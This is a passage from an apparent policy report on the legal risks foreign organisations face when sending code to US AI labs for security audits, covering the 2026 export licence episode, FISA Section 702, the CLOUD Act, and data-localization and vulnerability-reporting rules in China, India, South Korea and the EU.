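On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 back only to the approved US organisations, although the legal restriction had been lifted completely. Accounts from the time conflict. S&P Global described the June reversal as partial, while Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models "is now restored". Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing members, American and foreign. The international partners were still waiting when Chatham House wrote in July, and ENISA did not have the model until about September.

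The order almost certainly did not cover the older Mythos Preview. The licence requirement named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said at once that its other models were unaffected, although Lutnick's letter also refers loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could be read to include the Preview. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had the Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

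Both of those firms are American, and no foreign member publicly confirmed keeping access. The Next Web read this pattern as following the export rule. But if the rule didn't cover the Preview, it can't explain why ENISA learned around the same time that it would not get its promised access. Anthropic was probably more cautious with foreign bodies than the letter required, though this is an inference because the company declined to comment.

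### Reactions among allies and in Washington

French politicians from opposite ends of the spectrum reacted to the order in much the same way. Jordan Bardella of the far right called for support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the far left spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Regnier, speaking for the European Commission, said that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Christakis shares much of the anger but warned against concluding that Europe is better off without these models, because its hospitals and banks need them to find security holes before attackers do.

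Security professionals also objected. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. The higher figure probably includes people who spoke up later. The objectors use such models in their jobs, so they have an interest in the outcome, but also a good idea of what the models add to tools that attackers already have.

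DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that parts of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence service, also lost access to the model after the White House imposed limits. The agency counts as a US person under any reading of the export rules, so nationality can't have been the reason it lost access.

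### Why keeping data in Europe would not have helped

Keeping data on servers in Europe, as European governments often do to protect themselves from American power, would not have preserved access to Fable 5. If the order had arrived in the third month of the grid operator's nine-month effort to fix forty serious flaws, the operator would have lost the model that evening, even with its repositories in Frankfurt, its prompts sent only to a European data centre and everything it stored encrypted with its own keys. The order restricted who could use the model, and the American supplier had to obey wherever its servers stood. Fable 5 also disappeared from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where it came back later than on Anthropic's own service.

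Storing data in Europe reduces exposure risk to some degree but does not reduce cut-off risk, because Washington can take away the model, not the data.

The damage to this operator would have been modest. It would still have had any findings list saved on its own machines, and Opus 4.8 was available to check its patches. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that an older model finds the same flaws, also suggests that the older model is a reasonable stand-in during a ban. The stand-in would do less well at the work that makes Mythos-class models valuable, such as finding flaws that earlier models miss or testing whether several small flaws combine into an attack. A longer ban, or one that covered every strong American model, would leave the operator with whatever it could run itself, such as an open-weight model.

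An operator may not know that it depends on a given model, because the model can be built into another company's programming tools or customer systems. Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that licence duties can extend to these embedded models, and advises clients to look for them. Spencer Fane recommends contract terms that require prompt notice of government action, help with moving to another model and a right to leave after a long suspension. These terms settle who pays for an interruption, but they cannot oblige a supplier to break its own country's law.

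### The rule since the end of June

Neither model has needed an export licence under the withdrawn order since 30 June. Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane noted in mid-July that the specific terms remained undisclosed. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", and set no criteria, notice period or appeal.

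Kessler told Congress in July that President Trump's executive order of 2 June was the current framework for new models. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which makes the scheme much less voluntary than it sounds.

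In June, on the day that Lutnick partly relaxed the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. A foreign operator that signs up with both companies in case it loses access to one could therefore have to wait for access to both.

Foreigners can now buy Fable 5 like anyone else, unless the Commerce Department sends another letter. For Mythos-class models, the joint vetting that began in October lets a US official deny access to a foreign ministry or grid operator without issuing an order.

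## US surveillance and disclosure law: Section 702 and the CLOUD Act

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), one of the laws that foreign clients fear most, expired on 12 June 2026, the day Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic. It let US intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. Its expiry has changed very little so far, because surveillance that a court had already approved may continue until March 2027. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which concerns evidence in criminal cases, has no expiry date. Under both laws, the government demands data from the company that holds it.

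### Who can be a target, and what a company must hand over

FISA normally requires the government to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2008 Congress removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification describing their procedures, and the court could approve it for up to a year. The agencies then chose the individual targets themselves.

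A target must be a non-American whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). A target can be a person, a company or a government, and the agencies follow it through a "selector" such as a phone number or email address. The agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, but they don't have to suspect the target of wrongdoing. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that relates to US defence, security or foreign affairs.

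The European grid operator with forty unpatched flaws would easily fit this definition. A list of ways to switch off substations in a country that hosts American troops relates to US defence, and the email address an engineer uses to sign in to the audit service would work as a selector. However, the target has to match an item on the government's list of intelligence priorities, and a 2022 executive order requires collection to be proportionate and forbids taking trade secrets to give American firms an advantage. These rules should stop an agency from passing the code to a US switchgear maker, but they probably would not stop it from studying how the grid could fail.

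The government uses this power by issuing a directive, a written order that requires a company to provide all the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection and to keep the collection secret. Directives generally apply to data passing through a service and data stored on it, according to emptywheel (2023), a blog on national security law. In a hosted audit, that data could include the prompts containing code, the model's replies and the findings saved in the client's account. Zero data retention would remove the stored copies, but a directive could still require the lab to copy prompts as they arrive.

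A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the court has 30 days to rule and that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The client has no practical way to object because it does not know the directive exists.

### Does an AI lab count as a provider?

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive, and no court has publicly decided whether an AI lab is one. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* covers phone companies, email services and any "remote computing service". A related statute, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, defines that as offering the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. A hosted code audit looks very much like this, because the client sends its code over the internet and the lab's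 machines process it and store the results.

A lab's best counter-argument would be that a closed programme is not offered to "the public". The appeal court for surveillance cases has held that the definition of a provider applies to each service separately. A lab could therefore accept that it is a provider when it sells an ordinary product but deny that it is one when it runs a closed programme. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security to businesses generally but admits only vetted organisations to the highest tier of its cyber programme.

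Congress made that argument much weaker in April 2024. Two years earlier, the surveillance court had sided with a company that objected to a directive. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the company argued that it was neither an electronic communication service, as the law defines one, nor another communication provider with access to messages. The published opinions do not disclose what the company does, but people who spoke to the New York Times said the case concerned a data centre service, according to a summary by NCJA, an association of US criminal justice agencies. The appeal court upheld the ruling, and Congress responded by widening the definition of the providers the law covers.

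The added clause covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempts businesses that are mainly hotels, dwellings, community facilities or restaurants. Read literally, the clause covers every AI lab, regardless of who its customers are.

The Senate Intelligence Committee read the clause far more narrowly, writing in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that it was meant only for the type of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to apply the clause in this way, but advocates pointed out to The Intercept (2024), shortly before President Trump returned to office, that the promise would not bind the next administration. Senators drafted an amendment to put the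 limit into law, and the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth published its text. The Record reported that the provision did not make it into the defence bill of December 2024.

The wider clause probably changes little for a lab, since the older wording about processing already fits. It may matter more to a client trying to avoid the labs altogether. Suppose the grid operator runs an open-weight model on its own server in a data centre owned by an American company. That company has access to equipment that stores communications, so the government could arguably serve it with a directive, if the law reaches the company's foreign sites. How much the company could then hand over would depend on whether the operator had encrypted the server's disks.

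### Where Section 702 stands in December 2026

The 2024 act gave Section 702 two more years. U.S. Congress' *H.R.8322* (2026) then postponed its repeal to 30 April, and U.S. Congress' *S.4465* (2026) postponed the repeal again to 12 June. Congress did not extend Section 702 further, so it ceased to be law that day, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. Congress had still not restored it by 4 December, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

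The transition rules keep "any order, authorization, or directive" in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal think tank that wants the law reformed, made the same point before the repeal in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, in response to claims that the agencies would "go dark".

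Until that date, a company with a live directive must keep obeying it. It keeps its legal protection against lawsuits over the disclosures, and the court can still hold it in contempt if it defies an order to comply. The Congressional Research Service notes that when an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court decided it could still enforce a directive issued before the expiry.

The position of a lab that had no directive on 12 June is less certain. The government could argue that an authorisation still in force lets it order more companies to help carry it out. The lab could reply that Congress preserved existing directives, and that its directive would be new. No public ruling settles this. Adding another foreign target under an old directive is probably easier, because the court approves the procedures for choosing targets, not a list of names.

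Outsiders can't read what the court approved in March because the order is classified. By late September, the government was almost two weeks past the legal deadline for declassifying it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

Congress may still restore the law. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress begins, when their party will control both chambers. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, a plan Baratta described in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewing the law without major reforms.

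The best-known of those reforms would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. As anoni.net infers, this would not protect foreigners any better. Foreign clients could gain more from S. 3893, a bill that would also narrow the definition of a provider.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after 17 March. This would give a privately owned grid operator real protection, since the US government would have to show probable cause that it was a foreign power or the agent of one. A ministry would gain much less, because a foreign government is a foreign power by definition, and so is a company that a government openly directs and controls. Many of Europe's utilities are state-owned, so they might also gain little.

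Some surveillance powers do not depend on Section 702. The FBI can send a company a national security letter without a judge's approval, but it can obtain only limited records, such as a subscriber's name and length of service. The FBI could learn this way that a ministry uses an audit service, but not what the ministry's code contains. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, lets agencies intercept traffic and break into systems abroad without a court's approval, but it does not let them compel a company to help. The intelligence agencies may seek more powers. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to cover whatever the repeal had taken away.

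### The CLOUD Act and data stored abroad

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. In 2013 American prosecutors got a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account, and Microsoft refused to hand over the messages it stored in Ireland. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court had heard the case but not decided it when Congress passed the act in March 2018. Since then, a provider that receives a valid order must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

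An American disclosure order can cover files under a company's "control", which broadly means files it has the legal right or the practical ability to get. An American lab usually can't refuse just because its European subsidiary holds the data or the disks are in Frankfurt. Using a sovereign cloud may remove that control. A foreign company that does enough business in the United States may also have to obey American orders, so a European head office doesn't always protect it completely.

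The act did not create a new kind of order. To get the content of a customer's files, investigators normally need a search warrant, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The customer need not be the suspect. A list of software flaws is rarely evidence of a crime, but it could become so if criminals used one of the forty flaws to break into the operator's substations. American prosecutors pursuing them would then have good reason to ask the lab for the audit records. An agency that only wanted to learn the flaws would have no crime to cite in a warrant application.

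The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, also gives clients some protection. With some exceptions, it bars providers of remote computing services from voluntarily handing over customers' content. In the text published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, the ban covers only content held "solely" for storage or processing, where the customer has not authorised the provider to use it for other services. A client that lets a lab train models on its code might therefore lose part of the protection. The effect of a lab's right to review flagged prompts is harder to predict.

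A provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order on the ground that it conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for this, with a 14-day deadline. It applies only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs both countries' interests and the importance of the evidence.

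Britain's CLOUD Act agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU opened talks in 2019 but has no agreement in force, so a provider contesting an order for a German client's data has to rely on comity. Under this older doctrine, judges may take foreign law into account, but American courts have often ordered disclosure anyway.

The agreements are mainly meant to let police in one country send orders directly to companies in the other in serious criminal cases, instead of using a slow treaty process. Under the British agreement, American orders may not target people in Britain, but US prosecutors can still choose an ordinary warrant, which doesn't have that restriction. British and Australian clients therefore have a better chance to object through their provider, but they are not immune from US orders. They may never learn of an order, because a court can forbid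 the provider to tell them.

### What European law leaves uncovered

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's best-known defence against American surveillance, protects personal data, and most code is not personal data. Under the regulation, companies may send personal data abroad only with adequate safeguards. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. Their replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, relies on the 2022 executive order, which also set up a review body in the US Justice Department to hear complaints from individuals in Europe. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, in September 2025, and he appealed.

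A code repository contains some personal data, such as the name and email address of whoever made each change. If an American agency collected the grid operator's whole repository, an engineer could file a complaint about the collection of her email address, but the company could not use the same procedure for the forty flaws.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers part of what is missing. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational steps to stop foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign court order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the provider may comply only if the order is specific and proportionate and a foreign court can hear the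 provider's objections and consider the client's legal interests. The provider must then hand over only the minimum permitted, and tell the client first unless law enforcement requires secrecy.

Article 32 could help against a CLOUD Act warrant for a findings list stored in Frankfurt, because the warrant would be specific and the provider could cite the article when asking a US judge to limit it. The protection against Section 702 is much weaker. A directive is secret, so the provider can't warn the client, and a provider that put its European duties first would risk heavy fines and contempt proceedings in the United States.

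Article 32 also applies only to data held in the EU, so it does not cover copies of the grid operator's prompts on American servers. It is unclear whether an AI audit counts as a "data processing service", since the drafters had cloud computing in mind, but a hosted product that stores a client's results probably qualifies.

Providers could satisfy Article 32 most convincingly by making themselves unable to read the data, for example by letting clients hold the encryption keys. This works well for stored files but badly for an ordinary audit, because the model has to read the code unencrypted.

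### What an agency may do with a flaw it obtains

An American agency that obtained the operator's list of flaws would have to choose between warning somebody and keeping them for its own use. US agencies make such choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. A president can change the rules because they are government policy, not an act of Congress.

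An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to the process, for which the National Security Agency (NSA) acts as secretariat. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, a board decides. Its members include the Defense Department and the CIA, which may want to exploit the flaw, and Homeland Security and Commerce, which have more reason to get it fixed.

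The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and how foreign relations and American companies would be affected if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The rules favour disclosure in most cases. The board can also choose something short of full disclosure, such as warning an allied government in secret or publishing advice that reduces the danger without describing the flaw.

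These rules work better for common products than for the software in the grid operator's substations. When the flaw is in Windows, millions of American computers are at risk and the case for telling Microsoft is very strong. Nobody in the United States runs the operator's software, so the argument for disclosure would rest almost entirely on goodwill towards an ally. The operator could not make its own case, because it would not know the board was meeting.

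The NSA used a Windows flaw for years before it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread through unpatched computers, including those of British hospitals. The US government has since become a little more open about how it decides which flaws to disclose. It reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept secret.

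### How often the government uses these powers

No US agency is publicly known to have used Section 702 or the CLOUD Act to take a foreign client's source code or findings list from an AI lab. But in 2025 it emerged that agents in a child abuse case had served OpenAI with a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. That was an ordinary criminal inquiry into an individual, but it shows that prosecutors regard the laws on stored communications as covering AI companies.

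Cloud providers argue that the risk to business and government clients is small, and they have some evidence. Amazon reports that since 2020 it has not given the US government any content that a business or government client stored outside the United States. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to ask a company for its own data, where practical, before going to its cloud provider. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

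These assurances are better evidence about criminal warrants than about intelligence work. The law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands, the lowest of which starts at zero, so a company that has received 200 orders may publish the same figure as one that has received none. A company must also wait 540 days to report its first FISA order for a new product or service. If a lab had received one for a code audit service on the day Project Glasswing began, it could not report the order until the end of September 2027, unless the service counted as a new version of an existing product. A clean transparency report in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about secret orders for AI code audits.

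Past practice gives foreign governments more reason to worry. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA collected data from Microsoft, Google and other companies under Section 702, and that it also tapped links between Google's data centres abroad. Other NSA documents published that year described its hackers collecting the crash reports that Windows computers send to Microsoft, to help find weaknesses in a target's machine. An audit's findings would be far more useful for that purpose.

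A client has more reason to worry if American intelligence wants something that only the client's code can provide. An agency with a strong model can search open-source and widely sold software itself, but it can't search private code it has never seen. A foreign defence ministry that sends such code to an American lab therefore makes available something that would be hard to get otherwise. For a small utility in a friendly country, theft from the lab's network is probably a greater danger than a directive.

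## Data localization, secrecy and flaw-reporting rules in China, India, South Korea and the EU

American law governs what Washington can obtain from a US AI lab, but the client's government decides whether the client may send its code there. That government may also require reports of any flaws the lab finds, so both governments could have access to the findings.

### Storing, processing and exporting code

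Governments regulate the processing, storage and export of code in a hosted audit. The lab's machines process the code whenever the model reads it, and store it if they keep the prompts, logs or findings afterwards. The client exports it by giving someone in another country a copy or the ability to read one. Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. Secrecy laws and export rules restrict who may have access to the information.

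Whether a rule covers storage, processing or export affects which delivery modes are legal. Zero data retention can satisfy a rule on storage but not one on processing. Using a data centre inside the country can satisfy both but still break an export rule if staff in San Francisco can open the prompts that an automated system flags. Chinese regulators count it as an export when somebody abroad can look up data on a server in China. The US deemed-export rule rests on a similar idea.

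### China

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China, so a Chinese grid operator could not openly buy an audit from them. Chinese law would probably forbid the purchase even if they did.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, gives special protection to "important data", broadly data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Under the Cybersecurity Law, whose latest amendments took effect in January 2026, operators of critical infrastructure must store the important data they produce in mainland China and pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. Source code does not automatically count as important data, but a draft national standard of January 2022 gave as examples the core software designs and system configurations of critical infrastructure, as well as major undisclosed flaws. On that reading,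 an operator would have to pass the assessment before sending a US lab its code or a list of such flaws.

Other companies face fewer restrictions. Since March 2024 a firm has had to treat data as "important" only if the authorities have notified it or published a list that covers the data, so a Chinese maker of mobile games could probably have its code audited abroad. Code that contains state secrets falls under a separate law, revised in 2024, which bans sending secrets over the internet without protection that meets state standards.

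Buying the service would be another obstacle, because operators of critical infrastructure in China must submit purchases that may affect national security to a cybersecurity review. Xinhua's *Critical network product purchases subject to cybersecurity review* (2020) listed cloud computing among the services covered. A 2022 version of the rules kept the review requirement.

China also has the strictest rule of the four on reporting flaws. Three agencies issued it in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Vendors must share vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Sources differ on who has this duty. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, puts it on network operators, and ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*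 puts it on anyone in China who finds a flaw. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, lists it among the duties of companies that supply network products, which agrees with The Record and with the wording of the rule's Article 7. The two-day deadline would therefore cover flaws in a controller that a grid operator had bought, but probably not flaws in software that the operator wrote for its own use, because that software is not a product.

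The rule also forbids giving details of unpublished flaws in network products to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese company would therefore probably break the rule by leaving such findings in an American lab's records, even if it had sent the code lawfully.

Vendors that fail to fix or report a flaw risk fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to the law firm Garrigues. Losing the ministry's favour can hurt a company more than a fine. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a logging tool used in much of the world's software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

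The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that state hackers benefit from these reports. According to a summary by B2B Cyber Security, its experts assume that the ministry's database explains the steady supply of new zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. Microsoft suggested a similar link in 2022, after seeing Chinese groups use more zero-days in the rule's first year. The timing fits, but this evidence is circumstantial because Chinese hackers were also improving for other reasons.

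The rule can affect operators who have never dealt with China, because equipment makers sell the same products in many countries. If an American model finds a flaw in a European firm's substation controller, and the firm also sells the controller through a Chinese subsidiary, the ministry could have the details two days later. That could be months before the European grid operator has an outage in which to install the patch. In 2023 Wired asked six foreign equipment makers that appeared to be taking part in a Chinese flaw-reporting scheme whether they gave the authorities information about unpatched flaws. D-Link and Phoenix Contact denied it. Most of the others said that what they shared was fairly harmless.

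### India

India has no general ban on sending code abroad. Its best-known localization rule, an April 2018 circular from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires companies that run payment systems to store the full details of each transaction only in India. The bank explained in 2019 that they may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. The bank enforced the rule in July 2021 by barring Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers, and lifted the ban almost a year later.

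Source code is not transaction data, so a payment company may in principle show its programs to a US lab. But if a model tested the software on copies of real payments, its logs would contain transaction details. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, far longer than the 24-hour limit. The company could avoid this problem by testing only on invented payments.

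Ministries seem less willing to share anything. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers, citing the confidentiality of government documents. The memo covered employees' use of these tools, not contracted audits, but a ministry with that concern is unlikely to upload its tax software for an AI lab to audit.

CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued directions in April 2022 that give organisations six hours to report a cyber incident. Reportable incidents include break-ins and hostile scanning of critical networks, but not a flaw that the owner finds before anyone has exploited it. Organisations must also keep system logs for 180 days and hand them over on request.

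Owners of "protected systems", India's legal label for its most important computers, have a wider duty. Under 2018 rules, their security chiefs must share vulnerability analyses and audit reports with the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre. The centre does defensive work, but it is part of the National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency. If a grid operator's control system had this label, its security chief would have to report its forty flaws to the centre, whichever company had found them.

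### South Korea

South Korea has changed its rules the most in 2026, partly out of fear of Mythos. Its financial firms have had to physically cut their internal systems off from the internet, a practice called network separation. The requirement comes from Article 21 of the Electronic Financial Transactions Act and Article 15 of the supervisory regulations under it, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The government introduced it in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters (Park, *Fighting AI with AI*, 2026). It shut out Korean and American clouds equally, so it is not a localization rule.

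The authorities first eased the network separation rules on 20 April 2026, when they exempted ordinary cloud software. In May the financial regulator also allowed AI models for security work such as looking for vulnerabilities. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), 49 firms could apply, each with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff. Successful applicants would get a no-action letter, a one-year written promise not to punish them. In June, 김 (2026) reported in *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급* that ten firms had received one.

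The *비조치의견서* (no-action letter) from South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service sets conditions for banks that connect to foreign AI labs. It lists GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of the services it covers. The bank must use a paid business version under an agreement that the provider will not train on its data, and the service must hold at least one of seven security certificates, including the US government's FedRAMP. The bank must also monitor what it sends for personal credit data, block all other outside connections and keep logs for at least a year.

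The listed conditions do not specify which country the model must run in, although firms must still follow the general rules on outsourcing data processing. They also do not require the provider to delete the code or the findings. The conditions protect fairly well against carelessness by the bank and against training on its data, but they provide almost no protection against a US surveillance directive.

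도 (2026) reported in September, in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, that frontier models had analysed millions of lines of source code within hours in the first round. The regulator then opened a second round to 75 firms, planning to choose 15 and issue their letters in October. According to Park, the selection had not begun by 6 November. A run of break-ins at financial firms that came to light from 30 September may have caused the delay.

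The break-ins did not change the regulator's direction. On 5 November its chairman, Lee Eok-won, announced a task force to plan the end of network separation by the first quarter of 2027, starting with the best-protected firms. According to *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* (손, 2026), the regulator will also amend the supervisory regulations so that firms can routinely check their source code with AI without needing temporary letters. 도 reported that the regulator promised again on 1 December to lift the rule for firms with strong security. The rule remains in force, so a Korean bank without a letter still can't connect its internal systems to a US lab for an audit.

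Banks in the scheme must report to the government on the threats that advanced models pose, the likely risks in an attack and the defences that work, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). These reports are closer to lessons than to a list of findings. The science ministry may ask for more, as in May it unveiled plans to centralise the management of vulnerabilities and patches, according to MLex's *South Korea establishes governance framework against AI cyberattacks* (2026).

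Government networks have their own separation policy, run by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Digital Today's *KISA steps up support for public sector N2SF adoption* describes a new framework that sorts agencies' information into classified, sensitive and public, with different protection for each. Its guidelines have applied in full since 1 May 2026. An executive at a security vendor wrote in Digital Today that the framework is not mandatory and that public information could exceed 80% of the total at some agencies. He sells products for this market, so the figure may be too high. The source code of a tax or police system would presumably be classified or sensitive.

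The Korean members of Project Glasswing are mostly outside the financial rules. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body that handles cyber emergencies, obtained access to Mythos, the science ministry told Reuters on 3 June. According to Digital Today, SK Telecom confirmed its membership and said it was testing under "strict regulations and management guidelines", which it did not describe. Samsung Electronics has been widely reported as a member but would not confirm its membership to Herald Business.

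Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices in 2023 after its engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. South Korea also requires companies to get approval or notify the government before exporting "national core technologies", which include advanced memory chips. The software that runs a production line could contain such technology, so storing prompts in a Seoul data centre would not resolve Samsung's export concerns if an American employee of the lab could read them.

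### The European Union

The EU guarantees the free movement of code only among its members. Regulation 2018/1807 bars member states from requiring that non-personal data stay on their territory, unless the requirement is justified by public security and proportionate. The regulation covers only processing within the EU, so it gives no right to send code outside it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this ban into the Data Act. No EU law imposes a general duty to keep code in Europe, and Article 32 of the Data Act binds cloud providers, not the owner of the code.

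The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so each government controls its own classified material. If its government had classified part of the substation software, the grid operator could therefore break national law by sending its code to a US lab, even though EU law allowed it. Some countries also have their own cloud rules, such as the French certification scheme, for sensitive state data that is not classified.

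The NIS2 Directive governs how carefully the operator must choose the lab. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, water, banking and health. Article 21 requires operators to manage the security risks in their supply chains, which includes considering each direct supplier's weaknesses and security practices. An operator that handed over its code without asking who at the lab could read it, or how long the lab would keep it, would struggle to show that it had done this. Banks have a more specific duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires their contracts with technology suppliers to name the countries where the supplier will store and process data.

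Member states had until 18 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. In July 2026 the European Commission was still urging them to do so in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the duty may be enforceable in one country and not in its neighbour. The Commission has also proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act to reduce the risk from foreign suppliers that raise security concerns, according to its *EU cybersecurity policies*. Most observers expect the act to be used against Chinese equipment makers, but its wording does not exempt American ones.

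Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA. The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

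This duty starts only when someone exploits the flaw. None of the grid operator's forty flaws would trigger it, because the operator does not sell its software and nobody has exploited them. If the same audit found a flaw in a controller on sale across Europe, the maker could patch it without telling any government, unless there was reliable evidence of an attack. Under NIS2 the operator would have to report a serious break-in within 24 hours, but not a flaw alone.

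In October 2023 about fifty security specialists, from companies such as Google and ESET as well as civil society groups, signed an open letter objecting to even this narrow duty. They warned that the draft would give dozens of agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could misuse. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let the national team that receives a report delay passing it on to other countries in exceptional cases.

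### Whether the rules make code safer

Keeping code on site protects it from American court orders, theft from the lab's network and the lab's own reviewers. No contract with a lab offers as much protection, and for a defence ministry this may be decisive. Network separation also limits the damage after a break-in. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University in Seoul, told Park that separation had helped keep intruders from spreading to critical financial systems, and that each new outside connection gives hackers another way in.

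But attackers don't obey localization laws. They can use a strong model on whatever they can steal or reach, while the owner has to rely on human reviewers or a weaker tool. Lee, the Korean regulator's chairman, argued in July that closing networks and restricting access can no longer keep pace with AI attacks, according to The Investor.

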